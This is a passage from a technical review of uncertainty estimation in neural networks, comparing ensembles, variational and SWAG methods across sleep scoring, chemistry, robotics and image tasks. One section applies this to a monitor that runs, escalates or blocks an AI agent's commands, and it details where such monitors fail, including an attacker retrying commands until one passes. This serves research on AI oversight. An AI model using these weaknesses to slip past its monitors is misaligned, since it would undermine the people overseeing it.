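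The deep ensemble reduces ECE on foreign data by about 40 percent for U-Sleep but by only 7 percent for CNN-GRU. Even the larger reduction is uncertain, because the single U-Sleep network's ECE varied widely across five training runs, with a 95 percent interval of 0.032 to 0.122. Sørensen and colleagues conclude that averaging over networks generally improves calibration under shift, but they base this mainly on the log score and the Brier score, which also improve with accuracy. The U-Sleep ensemble classified 89.0 percent of foreign windows correctly, compared with 84.6 percent for a single network, which explains part of its better log score.

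Mean-field inference had the worst ECE in every column. On familiar recordings, the mean-field U-Sleep network was 94.4 percent accurate, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.056. Its ECE was 0.073, so at least part of the error must come from underconfidence. Odgers and colleagues predicted this kind of underconfidence on familiar data for linear models, and this network has almost a million weights.

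A Laplace approximation over the last layer made almost no difference. That layer has few weights, and 3.5 million labels probably determine them so precisely that the posterior has hardly any spread.

### Good calibration with terrible errors

A method can have a low calibration error and still make a few disastrous predictions. In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict the energy of arrangements of atoms, which otherwise requires slow quantum-mechanical calculations. They compared ensembles of five networks with two kinds of variational network, mean-field and radial, each averaged over 20 draws. The radial kind uses a distribution that links the sizes of the weights' deviations.

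Farris and colleagues used data on 7,815 titanium dioxide structures and 7,165 small organic molecules. For titanium dioxide, they also trained on a fifth of the data while keeping the test set the same, so that the training set represented some test structures poorly.

The calibration error compares how often the true energy falls inside the stated intervals with how often it should. The last column shows what percentage of the test structures in the top quarter for error were also in the top quarter for uncertainty. Chance alone would give 25 percent.

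| Training data | Method | Calibration error | Log loss | Largest errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, all | Mean-field | 0.13 | −2.9 | 42% |
| | Radial | 0.06 | −2.2 | 35% |
| | Ensemble | 0.10 | −4.2 | 42% |
| Titanium dioxide, one fifth | Mean-field | 0.27 | −0.5 | 55% |
| | Radial | 0.05 | 58 | 38% |
| | Ensemble | 0.20 | −3.3 | 55% |
| Organic molecules | Mean-field | 0.15 | −1.7 | 35% |
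| | Radial | 0.25 | 1.5 | 33% |
| | Ensemble | 0.14 | −4.3 | 53% |

With a fifth of the titanium dioxide data, the radial network had by far the best calibration error and by far the worst log loss, because some of its errors were far larger than its predicted uncertainty. In the calibration error, an error of 20 standard deviations counts the same as an error of 3, as one outcome outside the interval, but it adds about 200 nats to the log loss instead of 4.5.

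The ensemble had the best log loss in all three settings. It was also the most accurate on average, but in the two harder settings its rare large errors were bigger than those of the mean-field network. When Farris and colleagues also trained on the forces between atoms, nearly every method gave poorly calibrated uncertainty for the forces.

### Rejecting uncertain cases

If a system can hand some cases to a person, its accuracy on the remaining cases matters more than its overall accuracy. A risk-coverage curve measures this. To plot it, one sorts the predictions from most to least certain and moves a cut-off down the list. At each cut-off, coverage is the share of cases above the cut-off, which the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better.

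Suppose a monitor classifies five commands and gets one wrong. We count its answers from most to least certain, and the risk at each step is the share of answers so far that are wrong. If the wrong answer is the least certain, the risk is 0 for the first four answers and 0.2 after the fifth, so the average is 0.04. If the wrong answer is the most certain, the risks are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2, and the average is 0.46. Rejecting commands at random would give 0.2 on average, the same as the error rate.

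Sørensen and colleagues drew these curves for the foreign cohorts, using predictive entropy to decide which windows to reject. They also used entropy for three kinds of detection, discussed below. The order of the designs is again U-Sleep, then CNN-GRU.

| Method | Area under risk-coverage curve | AUROC, foreign recordings | AUROC, artefacts | AUROC, disputed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.054 / 0.055 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.44 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.75 |
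| Temperature scaling | 0.054 / 0.055 | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.44 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.75 |
| SWA | 0.049 / 0.064 | 0.80 / 0.84 | 0.49 / 0.70 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| SWAG | 0.041 / 0.052 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.51 / 0.69 | 0.75 / 0.74 |
| Mean-field | 0.052 / 0.050 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.027 / 0.036 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.76 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 0.026 / 0.048 | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.56 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.74 |

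The deep ensemble halved the area for U-Sleep and cut it by a third for CNN-GRU. The area also falls when a method simply makes fewer mistakes, so a fairer comparison divides it by the error rate, which equals the area that random rejection would give. The study's clearest evidence for ensembles is that this ratio also falls, from 0.35 to 0.25 for U-Sleep and from 0.40 to 0.30 for CNN-GRU, which means that a larger share of the ensemble's mistakes are among its most uncertain predictions.

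Results on medical images are less clear. *Variational Visible Layers* (Abboud, Lombaert and Kadoury) compared ensembles of five networks with fully variational networks and with networks in which only the first layer, the last layer or both were variational. The networks outlined skin lesions and lung nodules and classified skin and chest images. The paper used entropy to find the images that a network had got wrong, among both ordinary images and images altered by blur, noise and similar changes.

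On the skin-lesion outlines, the fully variational network was the best at detecting its own failures, but it also drew the worst outlines, with an average overlap with the correct ones of 0.76, compared with about 0.84 for all the other methods. Abboud and colleagues measured detection by the area under a precision-recall curve. Even a useless score gets an area equal to the share of failures, so a network that fails more often may get a higher figure for that reason alone. On the largest dataset, with about 78,000 chest images for training, the best results came from freezing an ordinary trained network and making only the last layer, or the first and last layers, variational.

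*Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues, 2026) applied variational learning to much larger models that answer questions about pictures. The models, ViLT and BEiT-3, choose one of 3,129 possible answers or abstain. Older variational methods could not scale to networks this large. These models were trained with IVON, a newer optimiser that keeps a running estimate of the loss's curvature along each weight and gives weights with higher curvature a smaller variance. Training with IVON takes about as much computation as training with AdamW, the standard optimiser.

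Wieczorek and colleagues mainly measure coverage at a given risk. If a model can answer its 300 most confident questions out of 1,000 with at most 1 percent errors, and answering more would exceed that limit, its coverage at 1 percent risk is 30 percent. With 64 draws from the posterior, variational training gave higher coverage than AdamW, with particularly large gains when the error limit was 1 percent or lower. It also gave better results than dropout for the same amount of computation. They chose the confidence cut-off using the test answers, which a deployed system would not have, so the coverage figures are somewhat optimistic for every method.

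### Foreign recordings and unseen faults

On the sleep data, most Bayesian methods improved the detection of foreign recordings, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.85 for the three kinds of ensemble. These results are less impressive than they sound because each recording's score is its average entropy over a whole day, or about 21,600 windows, which removes most of the random variation between windows. Even with this averaging, a random foreign recording scored lower than a random familiar one about one time in six.

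Spindle and Somnotate, two older sleep-scoring programs that are not ensembles, detected foreign recordings better than any of the Bayesian methods, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.86. But their probabilities were badly overconfident, with expected calibration errors of 0.089 and 0.144 on foreign recordings.

Adding a posterior to each ensemble member slightly improved detection. The ensemble of SWAG networks had an AUROC of 0.83 for U-Sleep and 0.84 for CNN-GRU, while the plain ensemble had 0.81 for both. Jordahn and colleagues had found a similarly small advantage with pictures of house numbers, financial news and molecules from another collection as the unfamiliar data.

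In Jordahn and colleagues' experiments, the extra posterior made larger ensembles worse on familiar data, but it did not do so consistently on the sleep data. The ensemble of SWAG networks had slightly better log scores than the plain ensemble on familiar recordings, but so did an ensemble of SWA networks, which has no local spread. The improvement therefore seems to come from averaging each member's weights. Jordahn and colleagues also ranked ensembles of SWA networks ahead of ensembles of SWAG networks on familiar data once there were ten or more members.

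Ensembles had a much larger lead in *Evaluating Deep Learning Models for Fault Diagnosis of a Rotating Machinery* (Jalayer, Jalayer and colleagues, 2024), which tested networks on vibrations from an electric motor's bearings. The data cover a healthy bearing and five kinds of fault. Jalayer and colleagues left each of these six conditions out of training in turn and checked whether high entropy flagged it. In a second test, they trained on all six and added noise to some of the test signals.

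They compared dropout and a partly Bayesian network, each with ten draws, against two ensembles of four networks. One ensemble used a single network design and the other used two. The table shows the share of signals flagged with a cut-off set using only familiar data. The noise columns average over four types of noise.

| Method | Unseen condition | Strong noise | Slight noise | False alarms, unseen / noise test |
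|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 71% | 74% | 26% | 9% / 10% |
| Partly Bayesian network | 70% | 79% | 25% | 15% / 10% |
| Ensemble, one design | 94% | 89% | 56% | 15% / 19% |
| Ensemble, two designs | 98% | 94% | 54% | 10% / 10% |

The gap between the methods was widest when the training data left out the healthy bearing. Dropout and the Bayesian network each flagged only 41 percent of healthy signals as unfamiliar, while both ensembles flagged more than 95 percent.

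These results probably overstate how easy detection is. Jalayer and colleagues cut each long recording into pieces of 512 measurements, starting a new piece every 200 measurements, then split the pieces randomly between training and testing. Neighbouring pieces share 312 measurements, so many of the "familiar" test signals were partly in the training set. A network would be very certain about those signals, making unfamiliar ones easier to distinguish. The methods also used different network designs, so the ensembles' lead is not purely an effect of ensembling.

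### Small training sets

Bayesian scores have a large advantage when there are few training examples. Raina and Schmah compared their mean-field Bayesian digit classifiers with an ordinary network of the same design. They tested detection with four sets of images: clothing, characters from many alphabets, Japanese characters, and letters in various typefaces. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the four sets.

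| Score | 500 examples | 1,000 examples | 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Bayesian network, predictive entropy | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Bayesian network, disagreement | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary network, distance between raw scores | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

With 500 training examples, the ordinary network's entropy was worse than guessing at detecting characters from other alphabets. Its AUROC was 0.15, so the network was usually more certain about those characters than about digits. It was also less accurate, at 84 percent compared with 93 percent for the Bayesian network. With 5,000 examples, the accuracies were 97 and 98 percent, but the Bayesian network was still much better at detection, so better accuracy cannot explain its whole advantage.

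The last row of the table uses the same ordinary network but replaces entropy with a measure based on how far an image's raw class scores are from those of the training images, adjusted for how close they are to each class. This recovers about 90 percent of the Bayesian network's advantage with 5,000 examples and about three quarters with 1,000. Much of the information needed for detection was therefore already in the single network's raw scores, but entropy did not capture it.

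The Bayesian advantage also nearly disappeared when the networks started from pretrained weights. Raina and Schmah took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained it further on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. The average AUROC over four unfamiliar datasets was 0.905 for the ordinary network's entropy and 0.912 for the Bayesian network's. Most current systems start from a pretrained model, so this result is probably a better guide than the digits result to what they would gain.

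### Near shifts and shared errors

Entropy detects unfamiliar inputs best when they are very different from the training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the Bayesian network's AUROC was 0.97 for pictures of textures and 0.93 for scenes, but 0.83 for CIFAR-100, whose photographs are in the same style as CIFAR-10's but show other objects. The ordinary network also scored 0.83 on CIFAR-100. Similarly, Li and Wicker's routers did worst at telling apart two sets of elementary science questions.

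The motor tests, in which the experimenters controlled the size of the shift, show the same decline. The ensemble with two designs flagged 94 percent of the noisy signals when the noise had about three times the signal's power, but 54 percent when it had about a third. Jalayer and colleagues count every noisy signal as one to flag, whereas by the standard of Guérin and colleagues only the wrongly diagnosed signals should be flagged.

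Entropy did not reliably identify artefacts in the sleep recordings. In four of the cohorts, people had marked windows where disturbances contaminated the signal. The single U-Sleep network had lower average entropy on these windows than on clean ones, and using entropy to detect them gave an AUROC of 0.44. An ensemble of ten such networks raised this only to 0.51, about the same as guessing. Averaging more networks does not help much when they are all confident on the same disturbed windows.

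The networks may even label disturbed inputs correctly, for instance if most disturbances occur when an animal is awake and moving. That would support Li and colleagues' point that a classifier's entropy measures uncertainty about which label fits, not whether something is wrong with the input. Whether or not the labels are correct, the networks' entropy is the wrong measure for checking whether a sensor is working.

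The atomic-energy tests show shared errors more clearly because the ensemble's uncertainty there is the standard deviation of its members' predictions. In the ensemble's best result, 55 percent of the largest errors fell in the most uncertain quarter of structures. For the other 45 percent, the five networks gave relatively similar predictions that were still badly wrong, so an alarm that sent the most uncertain quarter to a slower, exact calculation would have missed them.

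Disputed labels are easier to detect. Entropy was clearly higher on windows where two human scorers disagreed about the sleep stage, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77 for every method. But no Bayesian method improved much on the single network, since an ordinary classifier can already learn from its training data that some signals are ambiguous.

### Disagreement or total entropy

In theory, disagreement should be the better alarm for unfamiliar inputs, because it leaves out the ambiguity that every member recognises. Sørensen and colleagues tested this by splitting the predictive entropy of each method. These are the results for the plain ensemble of ten, with U-Sleep first:

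| Task | Predictive entropy | Disagreement | Average member entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, foreign recordings | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.80 / 0.83 | 0.79 / 0.79 |
| AUROC, artefacts | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
| AUROC, disputed labels | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.77 |
| Area under risk-coverage curve | 0.027 / 0.036 | 0.031 / 0.041 | 0.033 / 0.037 |

Disagreement between members had no consistent advantage for detecting foreign recordings. It was clearly worse for detecting disputed labels, where the average member entropy was best, as the theory predicts. It was also worse for deciding which windows to reject, because a prediction can be wrong when the input is unfamiliar or when its label is ambiguous, and predictive entropy reflects both. For detecting artefacts, disagreement had a small but fairly consistent advantage in the methods that sample around a solution.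 With the ensemble of SWAG networks, using disagreement raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.63 for U-Sleep and from 0.69 to 0.74 for CNN-GRU.

In Raina and Schmah's digit experiment, disagreement did about as well as predictive entropy. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, its average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.91 for predictive entropy, and for pictures of textures it was 0.56, compared with 0.97. Raina and Schmah blame the prior, which was a single bell curve for each weight in the CIFAR-10 experiment and a mixture of two in the digit experiment. They may be right, but the experiments also used different networks and images, and only one started from pretrained weights. Another possible cause is that disagreement shrinks in large networks, as Kirsch describes. Disagreement can work on one task and be close to useless on another, and predictive entropy was the safer choice in both experiments.

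Disagreement can still be useful as a correction. Wieczorek and colleagues average the probability of the chosen answer over draws from the posterior, then subtract its standard deviation. An answer with an average of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.20 gets a confidence of 0.70, while one with an average of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05 gets 0.75, so the model would abstain on the first answer before the second. This rule beat plain averaging for the variationally trained models, especially when errors were heavily penalized, but it brought no systematic benefit with dropout. It also makes the stated confidence too low on average, so they use it only to rank answers and keep the plain average when they need calibrated probabilities.

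### How much a single network achieves

Studies often compare an ensemble with an unmodified single network. The sleep study makes a fairer comparison by including several ways of improving a single network. On foreign recordings, temperature scaling achieved 12 percent of the ensemble's gain in log score for U-Sleep and 36 percent for CNN-GRU, while SWAG achieved 58 and 82 percent. SWAG adds only about a tenth to the training of one network, whereas the ensemble needs ten full training runs. However, SWAG still has to run 30 sampled networks for each prediction.

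SWA, which averages the weights of a single network, detected foreign recordings about as well as the ensemble. Its AUROC was 0.80 with U-Sleep, compared with 0.81 for the ensemble, and 0.84 with CNN-GRU, compared with 0.81. It needs no posterior and only one pass through the network for each prediction. But SWA was much less useful for rejection. It achieved about a fifth of the ensemble's improvement with U-Sleep, and with CNN-GRU it was worse than the ordinary network. A single network could therefore be enough to detect data from a new laboratory, but there is good reason to train several if the aim is to catch individual mistakes.

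Similarly, Wieczorek and colleagues report that in models that answer questions about pictures, a single draw from the variational posterior often gave more reliable answers than the model trained with AdamW. With only one draw, there is no averaging or disagreement between draws, so this part of the gain must come from the training itself. Variational training adds noise to the weights, which may make the resulting model less sensitive to small changes and less overconfident.

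The motor tests, in which the ensembles had a large lead, did not include this kind of control. Jalayer and colleagues did not report the entropy of a single ordinary network, although doing so would have taken little extra work because each ensemble already contained four of them. Without that figure, we cannot tell how much combining networks contributed to the detection rates of 94 to 98 percent.

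## Can the uncertainty set a threshold for acting, deferring or stopping?

Risk-coverage curves average over every possible cut-off, but a deployed monitor has to use a single one. That cut-off should depend on how bad each kind of error would be. When the possible harm is very severe, the cut-off is so low that ordinary calibration tests give almost no information about the probabilities near it. Most methods for correcting the probabilities also assume that new commands resemble the ones used for the correction.

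### The threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a command is harmful, H the cost of running a harmful command and c the cost of asking a person. Running the command costs pH on average. Asking costs c, if the person always decides correctly. The monitor should therefore run the command only if

p < c / H

If harm is 1,000 times as bad as asking, the threshold for asking is a 0.001 probability of harm. If reviewers miss 20 percent of harmful commands, asking prevents less harm, so the threshold rises to 0.00125.

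The monitor can also block a command without asking. Suppose blocking a harmless command is 20 times as bad as asking. The expected loss from blocking is then 20c(1 − p), which is less than c when p is above 0.95. With a perfect reviewer, the monitor should run commands with p below 0.001, ask about those between 0.001 and 0.95, and block the rest.

This rule uses only the posterior predictive, so disagreement needs no cut-off of its own. If nine of ten networks give a command a 0.0001 chance of being harmful and the tenth gives it 0.02, the average is 0.0021 and the monitor asks. But at such a low threshold, networks with very little posterior probability can determine whether the monitor asks. Suppose networks that give a command a 0.2 chance of harm make up 1 percent of the posterior, and the others give it practically none. The exact average is 0.002, so the monitor should ask, but ten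 random draws from the posterior would include none of these networks 90 percent of the time.

### Calibration near the threshold

Suppose a monitor gives 90 percent of commands a 0.0005 chance of being harmful, but 0.5 percent of those commands turn out to be harmful, ten times as many as predicted. For every 10,000 of them that the monitor runs, 50 do harm, which is as bad as asking 50,000 times. Asking about all 10,000 would have been a fifth as bad. This error adds only 0.9 × 0.0045, or about 0.004, to the ECE, and an ECE of 0.004 would look excellent next to Li and Wicker's best result for Granite, which was 0.015.

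It is better to count the harmful commands among those the monitor would run. If the true rate were 0.001, the chance of seeing no harmful commands in n independent ones would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at n = 2,995. Supporting a rate below 0.001 with 95 percent confidence therefore takes about 3,000 commands with none harmful, or about 4,700 if one is harmful. Even a good monitor would often fail this test, since one with a true rate of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of running 3,000 commands with none harmful.

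The test commands must also come from the same distribution as the commands the monitor will check. Three thousand commands from a few sessions provide less evidence than 3,000 independent ones, and a test on 3,000 file operations provides little evidence about network commands.

### From AUROC to missed cases

An AUROC does not directly show how many unfamiliar inputs an alarm would miss. To work this out, assume that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow two bell curves with the same variance. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

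d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. A cut-off that flags 5 percent of familiar inputs is 1.645 standard deviations above their centre, so the alarm catches a share Φ(d − 1.645) of the unfamiliar ones. For an AUROC of 0.84, d is 1.41 and the share is Φ(−0.24), or 41 percent.

| AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 0.5% false alarms |
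|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 11% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 5% |
| 0.84 | 41% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 40% |

Granite's routing variance had an AUROC of about 0.84 for detecting medical questions and 0.61 for detecting the elementary science questions in ARC-Easy. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, an alarm based on this variance would miss more than half of the medical questions and nearly nine in ten of the science questions. The last column corresponds to a team that can review about 50 of 10,000 commands a day.

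Real scores can do worse than this formula predicts. Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, tested an ensemble whose 32 members share one network and differ only in their last layer. The members' disagreement distinguished familiar photographs from similar but unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of 0.81. By the formula, catching 95 percent of the unfamiliar photographs would mean flagging 65 percent of the familiar ones, but the ensemble flagged 90 percent. The members probably agreed almost perfectly on some of the unfamiliar photographs, so the cut-off had to be extremely low to catch them.

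### A robot that switches controllers

*SAFE-CHEM* (Jones, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) uses ensemble spread to control a chemistry robot. Up to 15 networks learn to imitate demonstrations, each from a random quarter of 4,000 examples. The robot normally carries out the average of the networks' proposed actions. When these actions differ too much, a slower, rule-based controller takes over.

Each of the seven components of an action has its own cut-off, based on the variance seen in successful runs. At the strictest setting, the cut-off is the 90th percentile of that variance. Some steps, such as grasping, always cause disagreement, so a single high reading does not trigger the switch to the backup. The backup takes over only when more than two components have exceeded their cut-offs at least eight times in the last nine or ten steps.

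The table shows how often the robot completed each task in 300 simulated episodes, using the strictest cut-offs for switching.

| Task | One network | Ten networks | Ten networks with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a vial or beaker | 75.7% | 93.0% | 96.3% |
| Pick it up and place it | 67.7% | 69.0% | 96.3% |
| Insert a vial into a rack | 21.3% | 55.0% | 67.3% |

Switching clearly helps, but part of the gain may come from having a reliable backup. Jones and colleagues do not report how well the backup performs alone or after taking over at random times. In their tests, the alarm separated failed runs from successful ones with a best F1 score between 0.87 and 0.91, depending on the task. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were right. An alarm that always went off would have scored 0.67. The alarm's reported scores are somewhat optimistic because they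 are the best from a search over settings.

The insertion task shows the limits of the method. A single network dropped the vial or tilted it too far in 62 percent of episodes, and ten networks with switching still did so in 25 percent. Jones and colleagues say that switching did not reduce these accidents the way it did in the other tasks. Sometimes the vial sat slightly wrong in the rack while the variance stayed below the cut-offs, so the backup never took over. Most failures came from inserting the vial at an angle. The robot let go too early, the vial toppled out of the rack, and the backup could not recover it.

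In the lifting task, the switch sometimes came at a bad moment and the backup tipped the object over. Ten networks without switching had no accidents in 300 episodes. By the calculation above, this supports only an accident rate below 1 percent, which is ten times the threshold of 0.001. Training and testing used the same range of starting positions, so the results don't show whether the switch would work in an unfamiliar laboratory.

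### A filter that avoids uncertain regions

A safety filter can also stop a system from entering situations where its networks disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter for a controller that learns by trial and error. Before each action, the filter searches for a short plan that stays safe throughout and begins as close as possible to the controller's choice. If that choice would break a safety limit, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that would not.

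An ensemble predicts what each plan would lead to. Every member predicts the next state of the system and the amount of random noise. The filter then computes

certainty = noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance)

averaged over the dimensions of the state. With a noise variance of 0.04, a disagreement variance of 0.01 gives a certainty of 0.8, and 0.16 gives 0.2. The plan must stay where certainty is above a fixed level. Because the measure is a ratio, it tolerates more disagreement where the system is noisier. With a noise variance of 0.64, a disagreement of 0.16 would also give 0.8.

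The filter also computes a region around the planned path that should contain every possible outcome, and this region must stay within the safety limits. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the region contains every outcome, under several assumptions. The most important is that the ensemble's average prediction has no bias wherever certainty is high. If all members share an error, they will agree, so certainty will be high and the assumption will be false.

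In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the predicted regions contained the outcomes of 100,000 runs, but this test assumed high certainty without checking it. Frauenknecht and colleagues then tested a simplified filter on a pendulum, the cart and a drone, also in simulation. It led to fewer safety violations than an earlier ensemble-based filter that did not avoid uncertain regions, and the controllers performed their tasks about as well. The formal guarantee does not cover the simplified filter, so the improvement is an experimental result.

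*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly counts leaving the region of high certainty as a failure. Longer plans may weaken this kind of protection. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) reports that disagreement can fail to match a model's real uncertainty when the model predicts the future from the features of a frozen network. It also cites earlier work in which long predictions drifted towards well-known situations, and disagreement shrank as the predictions became less accurate.

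### A shield that does not trust the learned score

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the learned uncertainty a smaller role. A learned model predicts the progress, collision risk and uncertainty of each candidate action, and the system uses these predictions only to rank the actions. Separate fixed rules veto any action that would, for example, hit a mapped obstacle, exceed a joint limit or leave too little distance to stop. If no action passes, the robot tries stopping, backing up, replanning and finally asking a person, until one works.

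Each type of robot has its own rules because stopping distances and joint limits vary between types. Zhong and colleagues tested the system only in simulation, with 600 episodes per version.

| Version | Task completed | Collision | Human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rules nor ranking | 54% | 18% | 21% |
| Rules only | 55% | 4% | 15% |
| Learned ranking only | 59% | 9% | 16% |
| Both | 62% | 3% | 12% |

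The rules alone account for nearly all of the reduction in collisions. The difference between 3 and 4 percent is within the margin of error, so the learned ranking mainly helped the robot finish its tasks.

Zhong and colleagues also trained the collision predictor with and without a term that rewards calibration. AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.88 and 0.87, but ECE was 0.04 with the term and 0.14 without it. Even 0.04 is 40 times the threshold of 0.001. Their figures for missed collisions are hard to interpret. They chose each cut-off to catch 90 percent of collisions on validation data, so every method should miss about 10 percent on similar test data, but random scores missed 88 percent.

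### Rescaling on held-out data

Temperature scaling, the simplest way to correct overconfident probabilities, divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant T. T is usually chosen to minimize log loss on held-out data. It changes the predictions directly, whereas a posterior temperature changes the distribution over weights.

With two classes, dividing the scores by T also divides the log-odds by T. If a monitor puts a command's log-odds of harm at −8, the probability is 0.0003 and it runs the command. With T = 1.5, the log-odds become −5.3 and the probability 0.005, so it asks. The correction can therefore change many decisions near the threshold. But T depends on the whole held-out set, which may contain very few harmful commands with such low scores. The method assumes that one constant corrects both moderate and extreme probabilities, and that new commands need the same constant.

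Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Calibrated Bayesian Deep Learning for Explainable Decision Support Systems*, object that a single temperature treats every case alike. They use two temperatures in variational networks that classify medical images, moving uncertainty in opposite directions to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Two temperatures are more flexible than one, but they still don't guarantee that the correction will suit a new kind of image.

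When a network predicts quantities instead of classes, one can multiply its stated standard deviations by a constant. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, using networks that replace slow engineering simulations and had learned to predict air pressure and friction on fastbacks (cars with sloping backs). Tangsali and colleagues fitted the constants on 100 other fastbacks and applied them to two new body shapes, notchbacks and estate cars. The table shows how often the true value fell within the stated 95 percent interval.

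| Method | Fastbacks, before | Fastbacks, after | Notchbacks, after | Estate cars, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process on the last layer | 90.0% | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| Dropout | 51.1% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Ensemble of five | 68.1% | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The rescaling constants worked well on the new shapes, especially for the ensemble. They did much worse on aircraft wing sections, where the air met the wing at angles outside the training range. After rescaling, typical errors were 4.7 times the stated standard deviation for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times for dropout. If the errors followed a bell curve, the 95 percent intervals would contain the true value only about 33 percent of the time for the Gaussian process and 66 percent for dropout. Tangsali and colleagues did not test an ensemble on the wing sections. The familiar data would have given no sign that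 rescaling would carry over to new car shapes but not to new angles.

Multiplying uncertainty by a constant also cannot help if uncertainty grows more slowly than error. The ensemble's pressure errors were 35 percent higher on estate cars than on fastbacks, but its disagreement about pressure was only 11 percent higher. Multiplying the disagreement on both car types by the same constant leaves that 11 percent difference unchanged.

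When the ensemble's disagreement was used to detect unfamiliar car shapes, its AUROC was 0.88 for estate cars and 0.56 for notchbacks. By the formula above, a threshold with a 5 percent false alarm rate would catch about 52 percent of the estate cars and 8 percent of the notchbacks. Missing the notchbacks would do little harm, because pressure errors on them were only about 4 percent higher than on fastbacks.

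### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without requiring the network's probabilities to be right. It returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one:

1. Take n labelled commands that the monitor did not train on. Give each a score equal to one minus the probability that the monitor assigned to the correct label.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. Here α is the error rate one is willing to accept.
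3. For a new command, keep every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 999 commands and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 950th score. If that is 0.6, the monitor keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.4. A command with a 0.3 chance of harm gets only the label "harmless", so the monitor runs it. One with a 0.45 chance gets both labels, so the monitor asks.

The guarantee depends on the old and new commands being exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new command's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the set contains the correct label at least 95 percent of the time, however poor the network is.

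This is an average over all commands, so it protects poorly against rare harms. If 1 percent of commands are harmful, a monitor that always returns "harmless" is right 99 percent of the time but misses every harmful command. A stronger version calibrates on harmful commands alone. The monitor runs a new command only if it assigns that command a lower probability of harm than it assigns to every harmful command in the calibration set. With n commands in that set, a new harmful command gets through with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1). Limiting this to 1 in 1,000 takes 999 examples of harmful commands, and few teams will have that many realistic ones.

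Exchangeability rarely holds after deployment. A new version of the agent may write different commands, and an attacker can keep trying commands until one gets through. Zhong and colleagues include a conformal step in their system but acknowledge that deployment routinely violates exchangeability.

### Conformal methods for shifted data

Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 how to adjust conformal prediction when the mix of inputs changes. They weight each calibration example by the current share of its kind of input divided by that kind's share in the calibration data. If database commands rise from 10 to 40 percent of all commands, each database example counts four times as much and every other example counts two thirds as much. The method requires a good estimate of the new mix, and a given command must be as likely to be harmful as before. It cannot work for kinds of command absent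 from the calibration data, because there are no examples to reweight.

Another version, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, adjusts the cut-off during use. It becomes more cautious after each error and slightly less cautious after each correct decision. Over a long period, the error rate approaches the target for any sequence of inputs, even one that an attacker chooses. But the method needs the right answer after every decision, and if the system runs a harmful command, that answer comes only after the damage. The guarantee is also slow to take effect for rare errors. With a target of 0.001 and a step size of 0.01, the proven bound guarantees an error rate within 0.001 of the target only after about 100,000 decisions.

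### Last-layer ensembles

When a deep ensemble needs too much computation, a last-layer ensemble is an attractive substitute because it trains many small last layers on the features of one large frozen network. However, because these layers share the same features, they tend to learn nearly the same function, which removes the disagreement they were meant to provide. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) compared five last layers with five full networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the full networks' predictions varied about eight times as much.

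Gillis and Spadon tried two remedies. One makes the layers' weights point in different directions, but layers with different weights can still make the same predictions. The other adds a small extra layer to each member and penalises correlations between the outputs of these layers. They compared both with a deep ensemble. Each method used ten members and a small image network trained on only five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The AUROCs are for detecting the other five classes and pictures of house numbers.

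| Method | Variance among members (× 10⁻³) | ECE | AUROC, other classes | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.119 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Last layers with different weights | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Last layers with uncorrelated outputs | 9.3 | 0.090 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
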